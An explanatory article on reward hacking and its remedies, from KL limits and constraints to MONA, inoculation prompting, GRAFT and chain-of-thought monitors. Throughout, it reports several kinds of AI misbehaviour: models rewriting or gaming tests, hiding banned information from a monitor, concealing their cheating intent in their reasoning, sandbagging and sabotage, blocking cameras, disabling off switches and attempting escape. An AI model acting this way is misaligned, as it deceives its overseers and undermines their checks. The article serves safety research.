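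Language-model developers already use a method similar to the quantiliser, which is to choose the best of n samples. This makes any response at most n times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so best-of-100 has the same bound on harm as a quantiliser with q = 0.01. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) observes that best-of-n already behaves like a KL-limited policy unless n grows exponentially, and suggests that this is why adding another such limit has helped little. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a softer version, which picks among the samples at random but favours those with high scores. This gives developers another way to balance reward against the risk of choosing an exploit.

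### Constraints

A designer who knows what the agent must not do can write that down separately from the reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its expected return J_r while keeping an expected total cost J_c within a limit d:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 a day on quiet streets and 14 a day through a crowded square, where it has 0.1 collisions a day on average. With a penalty of 20 per collision, the square is worth 14 − 2 = 12, so the robot takes it. A penalty of 50 lowers the square's value to 9 and keeps the robot on the quiet streets. But if new customers raise the earnings in the square to 20, its value rises to 15 and the robot goes back. A large enough reward will outweigh any fixed penalty. A limit of 0.01 collisions a day rules out using the square every day, however much the robot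 could earn there.

The Lagrangian method finds a policy that respects such a limit by adjusting the price during training. The agent maximises

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

and λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. In the example, λ settles at 40, where the extra earnings of 4 exactly pay for 0.1 collisions. If the square becomes worth 20, λ rises to 100. The robot may have many collisions while λ catches up, which matters if training takes place in a real street.

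The limit also applies only to the average, so the robot can still use the square one day in ten, which gives exactly 0.01 collisions a day. A designer who will accept no collisions at all needs a rule that applies at every step. Shielding enforces such a rule by placing a separate program between the agent and its environment. The program checks each proposed action and replaces any that could lead to a forbidden state, however much reward the action would earn. It has to look ahead, since a robot that needs three metres to stop must start braking at least three metres before it reaches someone.

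Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, note that hard constraints often reduce performance and that Lagrangian methods need careful tuning. Their alternative scores a whole path on its best moment in reaching the goal and its worst moment in avoiding danger, then keeps the lower score. A simulated jet that reaches its target airspace and then crashes therefore gets a bad score. In simulated control tasks with continuous movement, the method was safer, faster and more successful than the Lagrangian methods they compared it with.

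Some rules are easier to express in logic than in numbers. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) describes a home-care robot that gets more reward for finishing its tasks quickly. Its owner expects breakfast after the shower and medication after breakfast, except on fasting days. Makarova and Abbas write such obligations as logical formulas and look for the policy that gets the most reward while satisfying them. Their method converges to a local optimum, so it may miss a better policy that also obeys the rules. They have tried it only on small examples.

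Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* that some constraints should hold no matter how much value breaking them would produce. A system that concludes mass murder is for the best could in principle be right, but it is much more likely to be badly misaligned. So an extreme estimate of value is a reason to distrust the estimate, and a rule that ignores such estimates avoids the worst errors.

A constraint can be wrong, just as a reward can. If the robot counts collisions with a sensor on its front bumper, it can obey the limit and still reverse into people. A shield that blocks the command for deleting files does not stop an agent from overwriting a file with blanks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) say in *MONA* that restricting an agent to low-risk actions works only in fairly well-understood environments, where designers know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to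 achieve any particular result. A language-model agent with a command line has many ways to achieve the same result.

With language models, it can be easier to set a minimum score than to list forbidden actions. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) steers a model while it writes, maximising one reward and requiring the others to reach thresholds. For example, a developer could maximise helpfulness while requiring a minimum score for harmlessness. The paper calls this satisficing, but the method satisfices only on the secondary rewards and still applies full optimisation pressure to the main one. The thresholds are also only as reliable as the reward models used to check them.

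### Penalties for side effects

Nobody can list every side effect an agent should avoid. Attainable utility preservation instead penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. One form of the rule is

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where Q_i is the return the agent could get on the i-th auxiliary goal, ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The auxiliary goals can be random, because breaking or trapping something tends to affect many goals at once.

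In the side-effects gridworld, suppose that a detour to keep the box out of the corner takes two more steps, which reduces the total reward by 2, and that pushing the box into the corner lowers the attainable return by 4 on average over the auxiliary goals. The agent then takes the detour if λ is above 0.5, even without any information that people care about the box.

The rule also penalises increases in attainable return. An agent about to be switched off can achieve very little, so disabling the switch would greatly raise that return on almost every goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alex Turner's doctoral thesis, brings together the main experiments. In small gridworlds, the agent avoided irreversible damage and left its off switch alone, but it disabled the switch when the rule penalised only decreases. Turner and colleagues then tried the method in SafeLife,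 a set of larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. A single random auxiliary goal was enough to prevent many side effects, with a modest loss of performance.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out that, because the penalty measures only what the agent itself could achieve, the agent could build a powerful helper to pursue its main reward while keeping its own attainable returns nearly unchanged. The penalty also misses damage that affects none of the auxiliary goals, which might include pollution in a place the agent never visits. A large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty, and raising λ enough to prevent that may leave the agent doing nothing. These experiments also used simulated worlds far simpler than the environments in which language-model agents work. For those agents, even an ordinary task such as installing software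 changes what they can do next.

### Short horizons

Some exploits bring reward only later. For example, an agent might weaken a test and then write code that passes it. Myopic training removes the incentive for such plans by reinforcing each action only according to its immediate reward, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. A myopic agent also gains nothing from preventing a later shutdown, but it has no reason to do useful preparation either.

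*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) shows how optimising a narrow score can harm overall results. A language-model agent was trained to manage a simulated food business, at first with each morning's onion order scored on its own. The scores rose, but the value of the business over 90 days fell. Onions shared delivery trucks and working capital with other products, and unsold stock carried over to the next day. The score for each order left out these effects.

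Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) tries to supply the missing foresight through people's judgement. An overseer estimates how useful each action will be later and adds that estimate to its immediate reward. The agent maximises

$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. The reward that later actions earn does not flow back to this one. The agent can therefore learn a long plan if the overseer sees the point of each step, but it gains nothing from a step whose only benefit is to set up a later exploit.

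Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. It scored highly in training but badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent scored lower in training but better on the separate tests. It had also tried easy tests, but the reward its code later earned for passing them did not reinforce writing them.

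In another task, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide whether to approve it from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the information in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as high as was possible without using nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance.

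The last task was a gridworld in which the agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent could put two boxes in the hole if it first pushed a box in front of the camera. If that took 20 extra steps, it would earn 0.8 more than by doing the task as intended. When the approval was good, an agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in a single box, as intended. With a long enough horizon, agents learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but the researchers could usually still find a horizon that avoided the exploit.

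MONA works only if approval is based on what seems good in advance. In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from each rewritten application. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. When approval depends on real outcomes, exploits that improve those outcomes earn reward again.

MONA also does not prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that stored the expected answers. The designer has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which may severely restrict very capable agents. Training with MONA removes only the incentive to plan an exploit, not what the model learned in pretraining or other training, so a model that already pursues a long-term aim could still do so.

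### What each method gives up

The drawback of a limit is easiest to see when the unusual answer is a real discovery. In the example with the sound answer and the exploit, suppose the response scoring 5 is actually worth either 5 or −5, while the sound answer is worth 1 in both cases.

| Policy | Share of the unusual answer | Average value if it is worth 5 | Average value if it is worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
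| Reference policy | 1% | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 7% | 1.28 | 0.58 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 10% | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 97% | 4.87 | −4.81 |
| No limit | 100% | 5.00 | −5.00 |

KL penalties and quantilisers treat discoveries and exploits alike because they use only the answer's score and rarity. Loosening the limit to gain more from discoveries therefore also increases the damage from exploits. If the two are equally likely, the average result is best under the reference policy and worsens as the limit loosens, so optimising is worthwhile here only if the high score is more often right than wrong.

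Constraints and approval can separate the two cases because they add information about what the designer wants. A constraint reduces performance little when the best policy already obeys it, and a lot when it excludes many good policies by mistake. Under MONA, the agent gives up strategies whose value the overseer cannot see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. Failing to learn it would have been a loss with no benefit, because the reward for winning at Go was correct.

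Farquhar and colleagues suggested MONA for special cases in which even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct.

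## Safeguards that correct the reward and catch gaming

A designer can change what earns reward, change what the model learns from it, or make gaming easier for people to notice, instead of limiting how hard the agent optimises.

### Repairing environments and graders

The simplest remedy for a known exploit is to remove it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how much work that takes at a large company. In February 2026, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes in its code to "the reviewer", even on tasks that never mentioned one. It was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding too many caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

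By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. Some flawed environments stayed in training too long because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

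Anthropic also took 80 real environments that it knew were exploitable and trained a large model on them. In simulated security tests, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It behaved worse than the same model before that training and worse than several released models. This supports repairing exploitable environments, but training on nothing else is extreme, and the experiment does not show how much harm the original one in ten exploitable environments would have done.

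Sometimes the flaw is in the instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test that asked GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, to show its ability at chess against a strong program. Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. Hoang then defined "your own ability" in the instructions as what the model can work out for itself, and Astra used the engine in none of five attempts. Five attempts are too few to estimate the new rate precisely, but it was almost certainly no longer near 100%. The definition may have cleared up a misunderstanding of the task, or it may have acted as a warning.

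### Rewards that allow for doubt

Even before designers notice a flaw in a reward, they can make the agent rely less on that reward in situations it was not written for.

Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot in summer, with a reward of −1 for each step on a path and −3 for each step on grass. In winter the robot comes to a frozen pond. The designer never thought about ice, so each step on it gets a reward of 0. Going around the pond takes 20 steps on the path, for a total of −20. Crossing it takes four steps on the path and four on ice, for a total of −4, so a robot that maximizes this reward will cross.

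The robot could instead use an ensemble of three reward models, fitted to the same human judgements from different random starting points. The models agree about paths and grass, but their data doesn't cover ice, so they score a step on it at 0, −1 and −5. Their scores for crossing the pond are −4, −8 and −24. A robot that used the average, −12, would cross, because going round scores −20. A robot that used the lowest score, −24, would go round. The models' disagreement makes the robot careful only if its rule for choosing counts that disagreement against an action. Using the lowest score doesn't change the robot's choices on grass, where the models agree.

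Coste and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold reward model as Gao and colleagues had done. Acting on the cautious score almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning it reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately, but that reward hacking persisted because the members sometimes made the same mistake. If all three of the robot's models had learned that ice is harmless, the lowest score would be wrong too.

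Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, derive the doubt from a single stated reward. They treat that reward as evidence about the intended one, and as evidence that is reliable only for the environment the designer had in mind:

$$P(R\mid\tilde R,M)\;\propto\;P(\tilde R\mid R,M)\,P(R),\qquad P(\tilde R\mid R,M)\;\propto\;e^{\beta J_R(\tilde\pi)}$$

Here R̃ is the stated reward, M is the training environment, R is a candidate for what the designer really wanted, and π̃ is the policy that R̃ produces in M. The constant β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. A candidate is plausible if π̃ earns a high return under it. A candidate that prefers grass to paths fails this test, because the summer robot kept to the paths. Candidates that differ only about ice all pass equally well, since the summer robot never met any. The stated score of 0 is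 therefore no evidence about ice, and the robot is left with whatever it believed beforehand. In the paper's main example, a robot whose designer had forgotten about lava avoided it by planning cautiously over the remaining candidates. (Assistance games extend the idea by letting the agent keep learning from what people do.)

However, the robot would also refuse to use a new, safe footbridge for the same reason. That may be acceptable on a delivery round. It is a bigger problem for a language model, because almost every prompt is new in some respect and somebody has to decide which kinds of novelty should trigger the safeguard.

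A designer can also score several objectives, because an exploit that satisfies one grader will often fail another. If one exploit in 100 gets past the unit tests and one in 100 gets past a code reviewer, only one in 10,000 gets past both, as long as their errors are independent. If both miss the same exploits, the figure stays close to one in 100. Setting a minimum score for each objective also stops a perfect test result from making up for a bad review. But each new objective is another proxy the model can game, as Anthropic found when its honesty reward taught the model to add caveats.

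### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting leaves the faulty reward in place but uses training prompts that permit or request cheating. Developers then use the trained model with ordinary prompts. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that a model trained on demonstrations of cheating on tests did not learn to cheat if the training prompts had requested the cheating.

The update rule suggests why. Suppose a model cheats 1% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 80% of the time under a prompt that asks it to cheat. In the two-action policy from the first section, rewarding an action raises the preference for it in proportion to one minus its probability. For cheating, that factor is 0.99 under the ordinary prompt and 0.20 under the permissive one. The permissive prompt already accounts for most of the cheating, so training has less to change in the model itself.

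In MacDiarmid and colleagues' 2025 experiment, permitting cheating through a one-line change to the prompt reduced the wider misbehaviour that came with it by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts. The permission therefore changed what the model learned from cheating. The Decoder reports that prompts strictly prohibiting cheating made the model more likely to sabotage and lie. It also reports that Anthropic has adopted the permissive approach, called inoculation prompting, in training its Claude models.

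Later work found side effects. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the method while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with an exploitable grader. Under four ordinary prompts, the inoculated model cheated on 23% to 45% of problems, compared with 42% to 55% after normal training. It also lacked most of the accuracy gain that normal training produced, and under two of the prompts it did worse than the untrained model. The results varied widely between runs.

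One likely reason is that Anthropic's October 2025 model learned from fixed examples, while Zhao and colleagues' model learned from its own attempts. When a model learns from its own attempts, a prompt that asks it to cheat also changes those attempts. If it earns full reward by cheating from the start, it gets little practice at solving the problems.

### The rebound and a penalty for shortcuts

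In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied how cheating develops during training. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never suggested it.

Cheating developed in three phases. In about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but included real checks, which their own programs failed. For roughly the next 15 steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, now so that the tests could not fail, and cheating became the dominant behavior. Both models showed this pattern across five random seeds.

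Wu and Tang attribute the rebound to too little reward from honest solutions. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never rebounded, but the weaker Llama model still did. When they limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, a lower limit made the rebound start earlier. A developer who stopped checking in the second phase would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

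Their remedy, advantage modification, uses the model's internal activity to lower the reward of answers that look like shortcuts. It works as follows:

1. Write pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the speaker takes a shortcut. In one pair, the speaker either closes support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closures, or fixes the underlying problem.
2. Average the difference in the model's internal activity between the two sentences, over 60 pairs. This gives a "shortcut direction".
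3. Score each answer by how far its activity points in that direction, and convert the score to z, the number of standard deviations above the average for its group.
4. If z is positive, multiply the answer's reward by 1 − ασ(z), where σ is the logistic function and α sets the strength. Then calculate the GRPO advantages as usual.

In the formal description, the score comes from the end of the prompt. All answers in a group share that prompt and would get the same score, so in the experiments the score presumably came from the answers. A randomly chosen cheating answer scored higher along the direction than a randomly chosen honest one 97% of the time.

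A successful cheat with z = 1 normally earns a reward of 3.5. With α = 1, the penalty reduces this to 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. With α = 2, the cheat earns −1.6, less than the honest failure. This fits the results for Phi-4-mini, whose cheating rate fell from 84% at α = 1 to 25% at α = 2. Subtracting αz from the reward instead leaves the same cheat with 1.5 at α = 2, which may be why that method worked less well.

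The table gives results after training, with α = 2. The researchers measured cheating while the model could rewrite the tests, and they measured correct solutions while it could not.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheating | Phi-4-mini: correct | Llama-3.2-3B: cheating | Llama-3.2-3B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction suppressed while answering | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
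| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage modification, subtracting | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Advantage modification, multiplying | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No access to the tests in training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The improvement over the AI judge is modest, and the table has no margins of error. The last row matters more for developers who can choose whether to give models access to the tests. Models trained without access rarely cheated when they later got it, and they solved more problems than any of the others. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access is generally simpler than their method, but they gave the models access so they could study how cheating developed during training.

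### Restricting what training can change

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the direction of each parameter update. They found that in training without reward hacking, the main direction of parameter movement changed little between steps 20 and 80, with an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means no change. The similarity was about 0.2 lower in runs that learned to hack the reward.

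Trusted-direction projection therefore begins with a few steps of supervised training on clean examples. For each layer, the method extracts the K main directions in which those steps changed the layer's output, and then replaces every reinforcement-learning gradient G with

$$G' = U\Lambda U^{\top}G$$

where the columns of U are the trusted directions and Λ weights each one by its importance in the clean training. With K = 1, a gradient that has a component of 3 along the trusted direction and 4 at right angles to it keeps the 3 and loses the 4.

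They tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and mathematics problems that contained a loophole. With ordinary training, the model found the loophole within about 50 steps. Its true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.51, then fell to 0.19 by the end of the first pass through the data and to zero by the end of the second. The true reward also ended at zero with gradient regularisation, the method from Ackermann and colleagues. With trusted directions, it was between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes.

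The method delays cheating but may not prevent it. With K = 1, the strictest version, the model was not fully exploiting the loophole after 400 steps, but with K = 5 and K = 10 the delay lasted only until about step 200. Based on the batch sizes, two passes take roughly 190 steps, so the comparison appears to end just before those two versions began to fail. The method also assumes that the developer has clean examples and that everything worth learning lies in directions those examples reveal. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary.

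Zhao and colleagues instead protect how the model behaves by default. They argue that a language model has a default persona, the assistant that appears when no system prompt gives it a role, and that this persona influences its behaviour in other roles too. A habit that changes the default persona will therefore spread. Their persona-preserving regularisation trains the model under one system prompt, s, and penalises any change in how it responds with no system prompt, ∅:

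$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta;s)+w\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\varnothing,x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid\varnothing,x)\big)\big]$$

An ordinary KL penalty charges the model for changing its answers to the training prompts themselves. This one leaves those answers free to change, as long as the default persona stays where it was. The following results are ranges over four system prompts, one of which explicitly prohibited cheating:

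| Training | Correct solutions | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37–43% | 0% |
| GRPO | 43–45% | 42–55% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 39–42% | 0% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 38–40% | 23–45% |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularisation | 43–45% | 0–0.2% |

The drop in cheating is far too large to be chance. Accuracy is only a few points higher than with the ordinary KL penalty, and that difference varies by about as much between runs. The model also stopped cheating under the training prompt, which is surprising because the penalty doesn't apply there. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the exploit so rare that training seldom reinforced it. When they trained a model directly on examples of cheating, the penalty only limited where it cheated: on 74% of problems under its training prompt and 11% under others. The reinforcement-learning result may therefore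 depend on the exploit being hard to find at first, and it comes from one small model and one exploit.

A third approach, GRAFT, lets the model learn to cheat in a part of itself that developers can later remove. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) published it in October on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. They start from a weakness of penalties. If training penalises only the cheats that a monitor catches, the uncaught cheats keep their reward and the model shifts towards them, so a monitor that works at the start of training can miss the cheating by the end.

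GRAFT gives the model two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters. When the monitor flags an attempt as a cheat, the attempt keeps its reward but updates only one of the adapters. All other attempts update both. After training, the developers delete the adapter that learned from the flagged cheats. In the experiments, this could also remove cheats that the monitor had missed. A plausible reason is that the deleted adapter had already learned to cheat, so the other one learned little from the missed cheats.

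The experiments in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used only small models and simple monitors. The paper reports that GRAFT often does worse on the intended task than penalising the reward, and sometimes fails to remove the cheating. It suggests that a developer with several monitors could use some to penalise cheats and others to route them.

### Held-out tests

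Both kinds of remedy need a way to check whether the model has stopped cheating, usually a held-out test that plays no part in the reward. Held-out tests catch special-casing because stored answers to the visible tests don't help on new ones. In part of their work, Zhao and colleagues measured cheating by counting programs that passed the visible tests but failed the held-out ones.

A pass on a problem with no honest solution is even clearer evidence, because it must be a cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports a cheating rate of 37.5% on impossible programming problems, or 20% when the prompt told the model not to cheat. These rates, measured in tests separate from the training environments, were the lowest of any Claude model up to then. They overstate how often the model would cheat in ordinary work, where most problems can be solved.

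Held-out tests catch wrong answers better than wrong methods. In Thaman's experiment, o3 copied correct answers from the grader's file, and those answers would have passed a further test. Catching this kind of gaming requires a person or an automated system to check how the model got its answers.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can read these steps and flag signs of cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model in training. On two common exploits, the monitor caught 95% of cases when it read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the model's actions.

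They then made the monitor part of the reward, so that the model lost reward for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but stopped revealing the intention, which made the monitor mostly useless.

The penalty depends on whether the reasoning reveals the cheat. Suppose a cheat earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, and flagged reasoning subtracts 1. A cheat with revealing reasoning then earns 0, the same as an honest failure, but a cheat without it still earns 1, so the update strengthens only the cheating that the reasoning doesn't reveal. A developer who reads the reasoning but keeps it out of the reward avoids this pressure to hide cheating, but gives up using the most informative evidence to train the model.

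This rule is easy to break by accident. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that configuration errors had caused some of its training runs to train on the model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* puts the share of reasoning exposed to the reward function at about 8%. Exposure makes clean-looking reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour, although it does not mean that the reward penalised suspicious thoughts.

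OpenAI's reports on GPT-6 Astra show how hard it can be to interpret a monitor's results. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks. The overview also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. The model has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to avoid detection, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

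Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor flagged 80 of those cases, while Astra got 40 flags. If the monitor still catches 80% of cases, Astra misbehaved 50 times. If it now catches only 40%, Astra misbehaved 100 times, as many as Sol. The flag counts alone aren't enough to tell which is true, but OpenAI has some reason to believe the first. Astra also did better on separate tests of whether it respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope, and most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests that told the model to evade.

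OpenAI treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection, behind training the model to behave well. It now monitors all outside customers' use of Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power. It also says that auditors need methods beyond reading the model's reasoning.

One such method, from Qu's *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), reads the model's internal activity instead. Qu built a monitor from an early checkpoint of a coding model, without showing it any examples of the model cheating. After reinforcement learning made cheating more common, the unchanged monitor detected it in the later checkpoint and located it within the response. This suggests that a monitor can keep working through some further training. Qu also used these internal signals to guide training away from cheating, but a monitor used that way may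 not keep working as well.

### When a fix becomes a target

A common objection to all these measures is that each one gives the optimiser something new to exploit. A repaired grader can still be exploited, and a penalty for visible cheating favours cheating that nobody sees. *Steering RL Training*, a 2025 benchmark of such remedies by ariaw, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, found that some models learned to exploit flaws in the monitors. Redwood Research extends the objection to developers, who can optimise against a test without adding it to the reward. If they keep changing the training until they no longer see cheating, they may be selecting for hidden cheating.

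The objection is right that training pushes the model to game the fix, but the fix can still help. Wu and Tang's AI judge was part of the reward throughout training, and Phi-4-mini's cheating fell from 99.9% to 31.6%. Wu and Tang counted rewritten tests directly, so the drop wasn't just due to the model fooling the judge. However, their models were small and trained for only 200 steps, and a stronger model might find more of the judge's mistakes.

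Several checks together catch more cheating than one. If three checks each miss 30% of cheats and their mistakes are independent, only 2.7% of cheats get past all three. Three monitors that read the same reasoning would do much worse, because they would all miss cheating if the reasoning stopped revealing it. A locked test file, a set of held-out problems and a monitor of internal activity make a better combination because they rely on different evidence.

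Checks are most useful when they are kept out of training. Using a test once to choose the best of four checkpoints can at most quadruple the chance of picking a model that passes for the wrong reasons. Training against the same test for thousands of updates has no such limit. Checks can also fail even when models are not trained against them. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as its models showed in the security incidents of summer 2026. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a misconfigured security exercise with no permitted solution. If developers adjust the training until models pass that exercise, they will need a new one to find out whether the behaviour has gone.
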